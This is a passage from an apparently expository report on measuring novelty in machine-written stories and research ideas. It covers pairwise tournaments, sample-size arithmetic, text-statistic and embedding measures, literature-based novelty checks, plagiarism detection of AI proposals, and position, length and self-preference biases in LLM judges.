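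The circles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, but the rankings still depended on the choice of opponent. The team ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only a fifth of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every chatbot with every other one and fitting the Bradley–Terry model slightly raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with the human ranking, from 0.950 to 0.964. It would therefore be wiser to compare each new story with several reference stories than with the same one every time.

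### Swiss tournaments

Si and colleagues' system produced about 200 distinct ideas per topic, or 19,900 pairs. To avoid comparing them all, the team used a Swiss tournament, another method from chess. Each round pairs every idea with another that has a similar number of wins so far, and the winner gets a point. No idea is eliminated, and five rounds take only 500 comparisons.

To choose a judge for the tournament, the team collected 1,200 papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024 and converted them into the format of its research proposals. It then paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked models which paper in each pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4 percent of the time, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 63.5 percent and GPT-4o at 61.1 percent. Giving the models examples or asking them to reason first made little difference.

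Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged a Swiss tournament among the 1,200 papers. The table shows the average scores that ICLR's human reviewers had given to the tournament's top ten and bottom ten papers.

| Rounds played | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top ten** | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| **Bottom ten** | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| **Gap** | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

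The judge's ranking clearly reflected something reviewers cared about. But the team chose five rounds because the gap was largest there, so the gap of 1.73 is probably partly luck. The gap shrank after a sixth round, which should have improved the ranking.

The top ten is also partly arbitrary. About half of the unbeaten papers lose in each round, so around 38 of the 1,200 would tie with five wins. The best paper may not be among them, since a paper with a 71.4 percent chance of winning each comparison would win all five only 19 percent of the time. A short Swiss tournament is better at producing a shortlist than at finding a single winner. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results would help to separate papers with equal scores, because it takes their opponents into account.

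The same judge did little better than guessing on the untried ideas in the main study. It may have done better on the ICLR papers because their authors had already run the experiments and debugged the methods they described. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or their reviews in training, since both were public. A judge that works on finished papers needs a separate test on untried ideas.

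### How many comparisons are enough

If readers have no preference between two authors, each author should win about half the comparisons. The number needed to detect a real preference depends on how far the true win rate, p, is from 50 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (80 percent power), it is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

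The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 from the power, and the 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 200 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Halving the difference from 50 percent quadruples the number of comparisons.

A finished study of n pairs has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). For the 92 pairs in TASTE, the test of AI safety proposals, this is about 10 points, as mentioned earlier.

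A small study is enough to detect a strong preference. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, 18 trained annotators compared 100 pairs of human and machine narratives and judged the human one more creative in 88. The 95 percent interval for the machine's share of wins was 6.8 to 17.2 percent, well below the 50 percent expected if there were no preference.

*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers on 30 pairs of texts. They agreed about which text followed the instructions better on 63.3 percent of pairs, but about which was better written on only 40 percent. The small sample limits what the study can show. The difference between the two figures is seven pairs, and the interval around the 40 percent figure runs from about 22 to 58 percent. Only one person reviewed each pair, so some of the disagreement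 may also come from that person's taste.

All these calculations require independent comparisons, but votes on the same two stories partly repeat each other. If those votes have a correlation of 0.4, 780 votes on 78 pairs give only about as much information as 170 independent votes.

### Whether comparison makes judges easier to sway

Seeing two works side by side can help a judge notice a real difference, but it can also draw attention to an irrelevant one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Another model was then told to rewrite each losing answer to sound more assertive, more learned and wordy, or more flattering, while keeping the facts unchanged. After the rewrite, the judges changed their preference in about 35 percent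 of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when they scored each answer separately.

In a second test, both answers followed the same three formatting rules, which a program could check, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both answers the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time when comparing them directly.

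A judge that gave every answer a 5 would also do well on both tests. To rule this out, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with an assertive one that broke some of them. Judges that scored each answer separately still identified the better one about as well as before, but pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules. Making the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive also moved those chatbots well up a leaderboard based on pairwise comparisons, but had less effect on one based on separate scores.

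How far style should be normalised depends on the kind of work. Normalisation is meant to remove differences such as an assertive tone, which shouldn't earn a research proposal any credit. In a story, however, a confident voice may be one of the reasons to read it.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that GPT-4o matched human preferences on MT-Bench 69 percent of the time when it compared answers directly and 52 percent when it scored them separately. Separate scoring did better on a set of pairs in which one answer looked impressive but didn't do what the user had asked. On those pairs, GPT-4o-mini was right 78 percent of the time with separate scores and 68 percent with direct comparison. The gap was only two points for GPT-4o, the stronger model.

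Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the answer the judge went on to choose. To fix this, they had the model comment on each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs to 78 percent, but lowered it from 67 to 64 percent on MT-Bench.

Separate scores may do worse on ordinary pairs because so many of them are tied. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score 60 percent of the time, but called a tie in only 4 percent of direct comparisons. With each tie counted as half right, separate scores agreed with reference scores 60.5 percent of the time and direct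 comparisons 80.6 percent. On pairs where GPT-5's separate scores were tied but the reference scores weren't, its direct comparisons were right 78.5 percent of the time, so most of the differences it found were real.

Direct comparison isn't always worth the computation it requires. When Landesberg had judges pick the best of four answers with limited computing power, comparing every pair worked less well than scoring.

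Judges sometimes find differences that aren't real. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. Both models still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, but they often picked a different winner when they repeated the comparison.

Forcing a judge to choose the better of two works can reveal a small real difference or produce a false one. Repeating the comparison several times, in both orders, helps to tell these cases apart, because the judge's choice should often change if the difference is false. Repetition won't reveal the error if flattery sways the judge every time. Scoring each work separately, and having a person read the pairs where the scores and comparisons disagree, can help find such errors.

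Nearly all of this evidence comes from chatbot answers, but side-by-side judging also inflated models' wins on RQ-Bench, a test of research ideas discussed later.

### Quick public votes and slow comparisons

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, collects far more pairwise votes than any panel of experts could. One of the datasets that Tang and colleagues used contains 106,000 votes on 55 models. The voters write their own requests, so the results reflect what they want from a chatbot. But they don't have to read both answers to the end.

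The company Surge AI argues that this ruins the results for creative writing. It says that voters often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, reward confident prose and neat formatting, and miss mistakes such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. The claim is plausible, especially for long stories, but the company gives no data on how long people take.

Its alternative, Hemingway-bench, uses more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers. They score each text overall and on eight criteria, including creativity and coherence, and explain their verdicts. The requests include bedtime stories, Beat poetry, business documents and emails to landlords, so the overall ranking covers more than fiction. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places, though newer models have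 since replaced them.

Surge sells human labelling of this kind, so it profits if developers decide that public votes and automatic judges aren't good enough. It also chose the judges from its own platform, partly for their high scores on earlier Surge tasks, which may favour people who already share the company's idea of good writing. Surge reports that the LLM judge behind another leaderboard, EQ-Bench, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. This is its strongest figure against a competitor, but the wording suggests that it was the lowest of several results.

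Surge collected five thousand careful comparisons and describes ten models, which make 45 pairs. If it spread the comparisons evenly, each pair got about 110, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a model that writes well from one that writes poorly, but not to settle the order of the top three.

If the two leaderboards disagree, the cause may be something other than slow reading. Hemingway-bench also has different judges and requests, and trained writers and general readers can prefer different texts even when both read carefully. To measure the effect of speed alone, researchers would have to give the same stories to the same kind of readers and randomly choose which readers must finish both stories before voting.

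## Computing novelty from text statistics, similarity and literature search

Careful comparisons take people weeks, but a program can score thousands of texts in minutes, so researchers have tried to calculate novelty from a text's wording, its similarity to other texts, or a search of earlier literature.

### Measures of wording

Perplexity depends on the probability p that a language model gives each word, based on the words before it. For a text of N words,

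perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of the probabilities is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words.

Unexpected wording raises perplexity, but so do spelling mistakes, rare names and nonsense. A new idea written in plain English may have low perplexity. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compared 150 human narratives with 150 machine ones. The machine narratives had slightly higher perplexity on average (7.36 against 7.03), but the standard deviation within each group was about 4, so perplexity barely distinguished the two groups.

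Another measure divides the number of distinct n-grams in a text by the total number, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "The key was flat and the key was old" has eight two-word runs, six of them distinct, so it scores 0.75. Longer texts tend to score lower because common phrases recur, and some versions correct for this. A random list of words with no repeats gets a perfect score, because the measure only captures how much a text repeats itself and doesn't compare it with earlier work.

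Neither measure correlated much with readers' ratings of the stories that Tutone and colleagues collected, nor did the Creativity Index or a measure based on embeddings, both explained below.

### Overlap with existing text

The Creativity Index compares a text with earlier work. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the index and a fast method of searching about 900 million web documents for matching phrases. A word counts as unique at length L if it isn't part of any run of L or more words that also appears in those documents. The index adds up or averages the share of unique words over a range of lengths.

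Suppose a ten-word sentence shares a run of six words with a web page and has no other match of five words or more. At match lengths of 5 and 6, the share of unique words is 0.4, because only the other four words are unique. From length 7 upwards, the share is 1. The average is 0.6 over lengths 5 to 7, but 0.83 over lengths 5 to 11. Two studies using these two ranges would therefore report quite different scores for the same sentence.

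Professional writers and historical figures scored 66 percent higher on the index than the models Lu and colleagues tested, such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, and the index may overstate the originality of newer ones, because it treats a phrase as original if the model learned it from a text outside the web collection.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* also found a clear difference between human and machine narratives, which averaged 0.72 and 0.53 on the index. But the study had labelled all the human narratives creative and all the machine ones uncreative, so this result shows only that the index can separate human from machine writing. Lu and colleagues already use it to detect machine-written text. The index averaged 0.71 for both accepted and rejected submissions to the ICLR conference. It would not detect a new idea described in stock academic phrases.

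*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure on individual phrases. Twenty-six professional writers read passages from *The New Yorker* and from language models, and made 8,618 judgments about phrases in them. A phrase counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both alone and in context.

The writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if its word sequences were rarer. Even so, about 91 percent of their verdicts on the rarest quarter of phrases were "not creative". That figure is high partly because they called only about 7 percent of all the phrases novel. Rare wording is still only weak evidence of creativity. GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", which is rare wording but didn't make sense in its passage. One of the writers praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", which consists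 of very common word sequences.

### Measures of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common. A simple novelty score is 1 minus a text's similarity to the most similar earlier text.

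Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose three proposals for catching a chatbot's factual errors have these embeddings:

| Proposal | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: ask the same question in six languages | (2, 2, 1) |
| B: ask it ten times in English | (2, 1, 2) |
| C: look up each claim in an encyclopedia | (2, −1, 2) |

Each list has a length of 3. The similarity of A and B is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.89. The same method gives 0.78 for B and C, and 0.44 for A and C.

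If a program treats any pair with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, it will delete A or B and keep C. If the threshold is 0.75, B is a duplicate of both A and C. A program that starts with B will keep only B, while one that starts with A will delete B and keep A and C. The number of ideas counted as distinct depends on the threshold and the order of the list.

Treating A and B as duplicates may also be a mistake, since A scored 3 out of 5 on the novelty rubric described earlier when B was the closest paper.

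Embeddings are still useful for removing duplicates from large batches of ideas. Si and colleagues' system used them to reduce 4,000 ideas per topic to about 200. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same system with 500 ideas per topic and had 138 left, so generating eight times as many ideas produced only about 45 percent more distinct ones.

### The variety of a set

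Unlike novelty, variety compares the works in a set with one another, so ratings of single works can't measure it. If a model wrote the same excellent story for everyone, and each reader saw it once, it would be rated highly. Only someone who received the story from several people would notice the repetition.

One way to measure variety is to average the cosine similarity of all the pairs in a set. Another is to sort the works by their main idea and calculate the effective number of ideas. If pᵢ is the share of works that use idea i,

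effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally common ideas have an effective number of 10. If one idea accounts for 80 percent of the works and two others for 10 percent each, the effective number is about 1.9.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8.

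Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, although models from one family may well share much of their training.

It is hard to tell from these figures alone how repetitive the models are. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they can score as similar even when their ideas differ. Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this as a guide to the scale, not a baseline.

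Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated how much this matters by pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the team sorted the ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of them were above 0.8. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61 percent were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do seem to repeat themselves, but a similarity of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition than it first appears.

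The two teams also describe the metaphors about time differently. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90 percent compared time to a river and 3 percent to weaving. This makes the models look even more repetitive on this request than the two groups suggested. But time isn't typical, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

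Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

Whether a new prompt seems to work also depends on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety almost tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The prompt may have changed the models' language more than their ideas.

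### Machine ideas and published research

Published papers can serve as a human baseline for research ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, used 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they used a language model to help identify four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies and each proposed an idea.

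GPT-5.4-mini labelled every human and machine idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used, with seven options for each. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers, with average kappas of 0.84 and 0.81.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
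| Evenness of the seven kinds of gap | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Evenness of the seven kinds of method | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

Evenness is based on the same sum as the effective number of ideas, rescaled so that 1 means all seven kinds are equally common.

A proposal to combine two methods can be excellent, so a reviewer who reads only one has no reason to mark it down. A model's tendency to propose such combinations is visible only across many proposals. In both models that Chen and colleagues tested for the effect of more reasoning, it increased the share of ideas about connecting separate work, from 50 to 71 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

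The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Thousands of research teams wrote the published papers, so the ideas in those papers should be more varied than those of any single model. But the ideas from all nine models were skewed in the same direction, so using several models wouldn't restore the missing variety.

The task may also have encouraged the models to connect things, because it gave them a few papers and asked for gaps across those papers. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but those prompts also started from a set of papers. Human researchers can also draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues, which may lead them to different kinds of ideas.

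### Checking an idea against the literature

To find out whether a particular research idea is new, someone has to look for earlier papers that already contain it. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, automated this with a system called the Idea Novelty Checker. This is the system mentioned earlier from Zhang and colleagues' survey. It works in four steps:

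1. A language model extracts keywords from the idea and suggests titles that a similar paper might have. For the six-language proposal, the keywords might include "factual consistency" and "multilingual".
2. The program searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for these keywords and titles. It also uses the whole idea to search for similar passages inside papers, which can find work that uses different terms.
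3. The program keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model then ranks them by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application, and the top ten go through to the last step.
4. A language model compares the idea with the titles and abstracts of those ten papers. Its prompt includes 15 examples that experts have already labelled. It decides whether the idea is novel and explains why, with references to the papers.

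An idea counts as novel if it differs from all ten papers in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. It also counts if it combines these in a new way or applies them in a new field. This definition is generous enough that the six-language proposal would probably pass, and so might an old method with a new way of testing it.

The 81 percent accuracy reported earlier means 26 correct verdicts on 32 ideas, with a 95 percent interval from about 65 to 91 percent. The novelty check from Si and colleagues' system, using the same language model, GPT-4o, scored 78 percent, only one fewer correct verdict. The check from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, scored 47 percent, partly because it reached no decision on 18 of the ideas.

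All three checks received the same ten papers for each idea, and the experts based their labels on those papers alone, so the test measured the final verdict but not the literature search. The experts were two of the system's developers and had also labelled the examples in its prompt, which may have helped it match their opinions.

Shahid and colleagues tested the search separately on 58 ideas already known to be unoriginal. The full system recognised 90 percent of them. It recognised 14 percent when it ranked papers by general relevance instead of by the parts of the idea, and 5 percent with keyword search alone. A program that called every idea unoriginal would score 100 percent on this test, so the test doesn't measure how often the system mistakes new ideas for unoriginal ones.

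The fall from 90 to 14 percent is surprisingly large, given that the two ranking methods agreed on about eight of the ten papers. One or two crucial papers may have caused it, since missing a single paper can make an old idea look new.

More elaborate comparisons don't necessarily help. Zhang and colleagues describe a newer system that separately compares an idea's problem, method and findings with earlier work. Its scores for 93 ideas had a Spearman correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings, almost the same as GPT-5 Mini's 0.385.

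### Asking experts to find the source

Reviewers who score a proposal for novelty usually rely on the papers they remember. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents, including 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' system on topics the experts had chosen. The other 14 were examples that developers had already published, four from Si and colleagues and ten from The AI Scientist.

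The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed, and changed the score if necessary.

They confirmed a 5 for 14 percent of the documents and a 4 for another 10 percent, for a total of 24 percent. The total rises to 36 percent if cases in which they couldn't reach the authors are included. One of Si and colleagues' own published examples, on measuring a model's uncertainty, matched a 2023 paper step by step, with the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" renamed a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed the match.

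The study included no human proposals, so it can't show whether people do this less often. Experts who have been told to expect plagiarism may find too much of it, and an earlier paper's authors may be quick to recognise their own work. Some authors did disagree, however, and in four cases they lowered the score by two points or more. A close match doesn't prove that the model copied the paper, since it may have arrived at the same method independently, but the match is a problem in both cases for someone who wants to publish the idea.

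With only 50 documents, the true share could be from about 14 to 37 percent. Even 14 percent is far above the roughly 1 percent of proposals that the system's own plagiarism check removes.

Gupta and Pruthi tested automatic detectors by having GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows how many of these copies two language models recognised.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
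|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty was finding it. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the copies. Gupta and Pruthi also tried 36 of the proposals on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, but neither identified any of them as copies. The test contained no original proposals, so it couldn't measure how often these methods wrongly flag original work.

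These were 2024 models, and newer ones may search better. But the copies were easier to trace than most real ones, because each came from a single paper.

### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on the question, and most of them need some human judgement as well.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find garbled or repetitive text | Perplexity and distinct n-grams | A reader, because experimental prose can look garbled |
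| Find borrowed wording | Creativity Index | A text collection that covers the model's likely sources |
| Remove near-duplicates from a large batch | Cosine similarity | A threshold set on pairs that people have labelled |
| Compare the variety of two models | Effective number of ideas, with the same prompts for both | Human answers to the same prompts, and quality ratings |
| Check whether a research idea is new | Literature search and comparison with the closest papers | An expert told to look for the source |
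| Judge whether a story feels fresh | None of these alone | Readers who know the genre |

Quality ratings matter when comparing the variety of models' outputs because a model can produce very varied nonsense. When searching the literature for a research idea, a single matching paper can show that the idea is old, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it is new, because the search may have missed a relevant paper.

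## Setting up a language model as judge and testing it for bias

Evaluators can ask a language model whether a story's ending works or an experiment is worth running, which no formula can calculate. The model's answer will usually sound sensible whether or not it is right, so evaluators need to set up the judge carefully and compare its verdicts with people's.

### The procedure

The judge should be a capable model, preferably from a different family than the models it will judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found that models that solved more maths, factual and coding problems were better at picking out correct answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Skill at such problems may matter less for judging writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gave 14 general models pairs of texts for which people had stated a subjective preference.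 On average, the models chose the preferred text 53.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and models that reason before answering were not consistently better. Reward models, which developers train to predict preferences, reached 58.2 percent. It is worth trying several judges on a few dozen labelled pairs before settling on one.

The prompt should contain the rubric and name anything the judge should ignore. Its wording should stay the same throughout a study because changing it can change many verdicts, as later results on research ideas show.

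The prompt should also specify the format of the answer, such as a last line containing only "A", "B" or "tie", so that a program can read it. Some models fail to follow the format. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, and the share of usable verdicts ranged from 63 to 100 percent. Evaluators should report these failures, because a judge may fail more often on certain kinds of text.

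Asking a judge for reasons makes its verdict easier to check but not necessarily better. In the same study, asking for reasons didn't consistently bring the judges closer to human preferences, and when judges disagreed with people, they often gave reasons that supported their own verdict. Judging each criterion in a separate request can reduce the halo effect, but it lowered every judge's agreement with people when the judge also had to give reasons.

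Next, the judge should see each pair in both orders, several times. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) compared the novelty of research ideas using three calls for each order. The idea that won more of the six calls won the comparison, and three wins each counted as a tie. Fewer calls may be enough. When the paper's judges scored ideas one at a time, using one call instead of three changed the measure of accuracy by −4.7 to +2.0 points, depending on the judge and the ideas.

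A study that calls the judge only once for each order of the two works needs a rule for conflicting answers. Chen and colleagues recorded a tie if the two calls named different winners, but kept the winner if one call named a winner and the other called a tie. It helps to record whether a tie came from the judge calling one or from the calls naming two different winners, since only the first suggests that the works are about equally good.

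The last step is to have people label a random sample of the same works and compare their labels with the judge's. Percent agreement can mislead here too. The best judge in Mikhailov and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8 percent of the human labels, but always giving the most common label would have matched 66.0 percent, because people called 95 percent of the comparisons on safety and 72 percent of those on truthfulness a tie. On macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, Gemini scored 49.4, while always giving the most common label scored 28.3.

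### Order bias

Swapping the order of two works shows whether order affects a judge's choice. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four open models compared chatbot answers in both orders, and the winner changed in 55.4 percent of pairs. The rate ranged from 42 percent for the Qwen judge to 79 percent for Gemma.

An uncertain judge will also contradict itself sometimes, even if it ignores the order. Suppose it picks the answer it favours with probability p each time. The winner changes if it picks that answer in one order but not the other:

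chance of a change = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 50 percent, so a higher rate points to order bias. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q changes the winner whenever it picks the same position twice:

chance of a change = q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's 79 percent rate of changed verdicts is consistent with a judge that picks the first answer 88 percent of the time. A rate below 50 percent could reflect either uncertainty or mild order bias, and the share of wins for the first position can show which.

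The direction of position bias is hard to predict. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The models chose the description shown first between 11 and 92 percent of the time, depending on the model and the texts. GPT-3.5 chose it 11 percent of the time in one run and 49 percent in another run of the same task on the same day.

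Averaging over both orders stops position from favouring either side, but it also pulls the result towards 50 percent. Suppose a judge decides 40 percent of pairs by position, the median in Żatuchin's analysis, and picks the machine story in 80 percent of the others. Each side gets half of the verdicts on the pairs decided by position, so the machine stories win 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 percent overall. Dropping those pairs would bring the figure back to 80 percent, but it would then cover only the pairs where the judge picked the same story in both orders.

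### Length bias

A judge shows evidence of length bias if it picks the longer work more often than people do with the same pairs. The comparison with people is needed because the longer work may be better. If readers choose the longer of two stories 55 percent of the time and a judge chooses it 70 percent of the time, the extra 15 percentage points are evidence of bias. Ten of Mikhailov and colleagues' 12 judges picked the longer work more often than people did.

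A more direct test is to pad a story with paragraphs that repeat what the reader already knows. If its score goes up, the judge is rewarding length.

The simplest correction for length bias is a word limit, as suggested earlier for research proposals. Another is to tell the judge to ignore length, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) did in one version of its prompt, but the evaluator then has to repeat the bias test to see whether the instruction worked. A third is to estimate how often each author would have won if both works had been equally long. AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for chatbots, publishes these corrected win rates. This method can also remove credit for useful content, since a research proposal may be longer because it includes a control experiment that its rival lacks.

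### Why a judge might score its own work highly

Models often rate their own writing higher than writing by people or other models. This may be because the writing is better, because the judge recognises it as its own, or because the judge favours familiar text (text with low perplexity). Only the last two would be self-preference, because they raise the score above what the writing deserves.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, compared their summaries with those of people and other models, and separately tried to identify their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time. Training the other two models to recognise their own summaries raised their accuracy above 90 percent. The better a model became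 at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

This suggests that recognition causes self-preference but doesn't prove it, because the training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have changed both measures. Another test labelled each summary with the wrong author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled as their own. A label can therefore influence a judge, although most judges see no labels.

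Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They compared models' verdicts with people's votes from Chatbot Arena. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers (text the model rates as highly probable) more strongly than people did. The difference was about as large when another model had written the answer. However, they couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest apparent self-preference of the eight judges.

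GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer. Even a perfect judge could produce such a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show bias. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95 percent of pairs and people choose the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. They will prefer the other answer in 14 percent of pairs, close to the 12 percent in the data. But they will be mistaken in about two-thirds of those pairs, so a judge that is always right will agree with them in only 32 percent of them.

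### Controlling for quality

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions whose answers a program could check. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97 percent of the time when it preferred its own answer, so most of its preference for its own work was justified. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time.

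Even that may not be favouritism, since a model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell which solution is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, its own authorship had made no difference.

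Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10 percent of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers to maths problems slightly less than other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but on only 20 problems. The evidence for open-ended tasks is weaker because the team had to rely on other language models to judge which answer was better.

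Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden and the analysis controlled for quality and for how harshly each judge scored. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of its actual source. Evaluators should therefore hide authors' names from LLM judges as well as from people.

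### Self-preference and preference for machine text

A judge that prefers its own stories to human ones may favour its own writing or machine writing in general. Telling these apart requires several models to judge one another's work. The figures in the invented example below are the share of comparisons in which each judge picked a machine story over a human one.

| Judge | Model A's stories | Model B's stories |
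|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 66% |
| Model B | 74% | 70% |
| Human readers | 50% | 40% |

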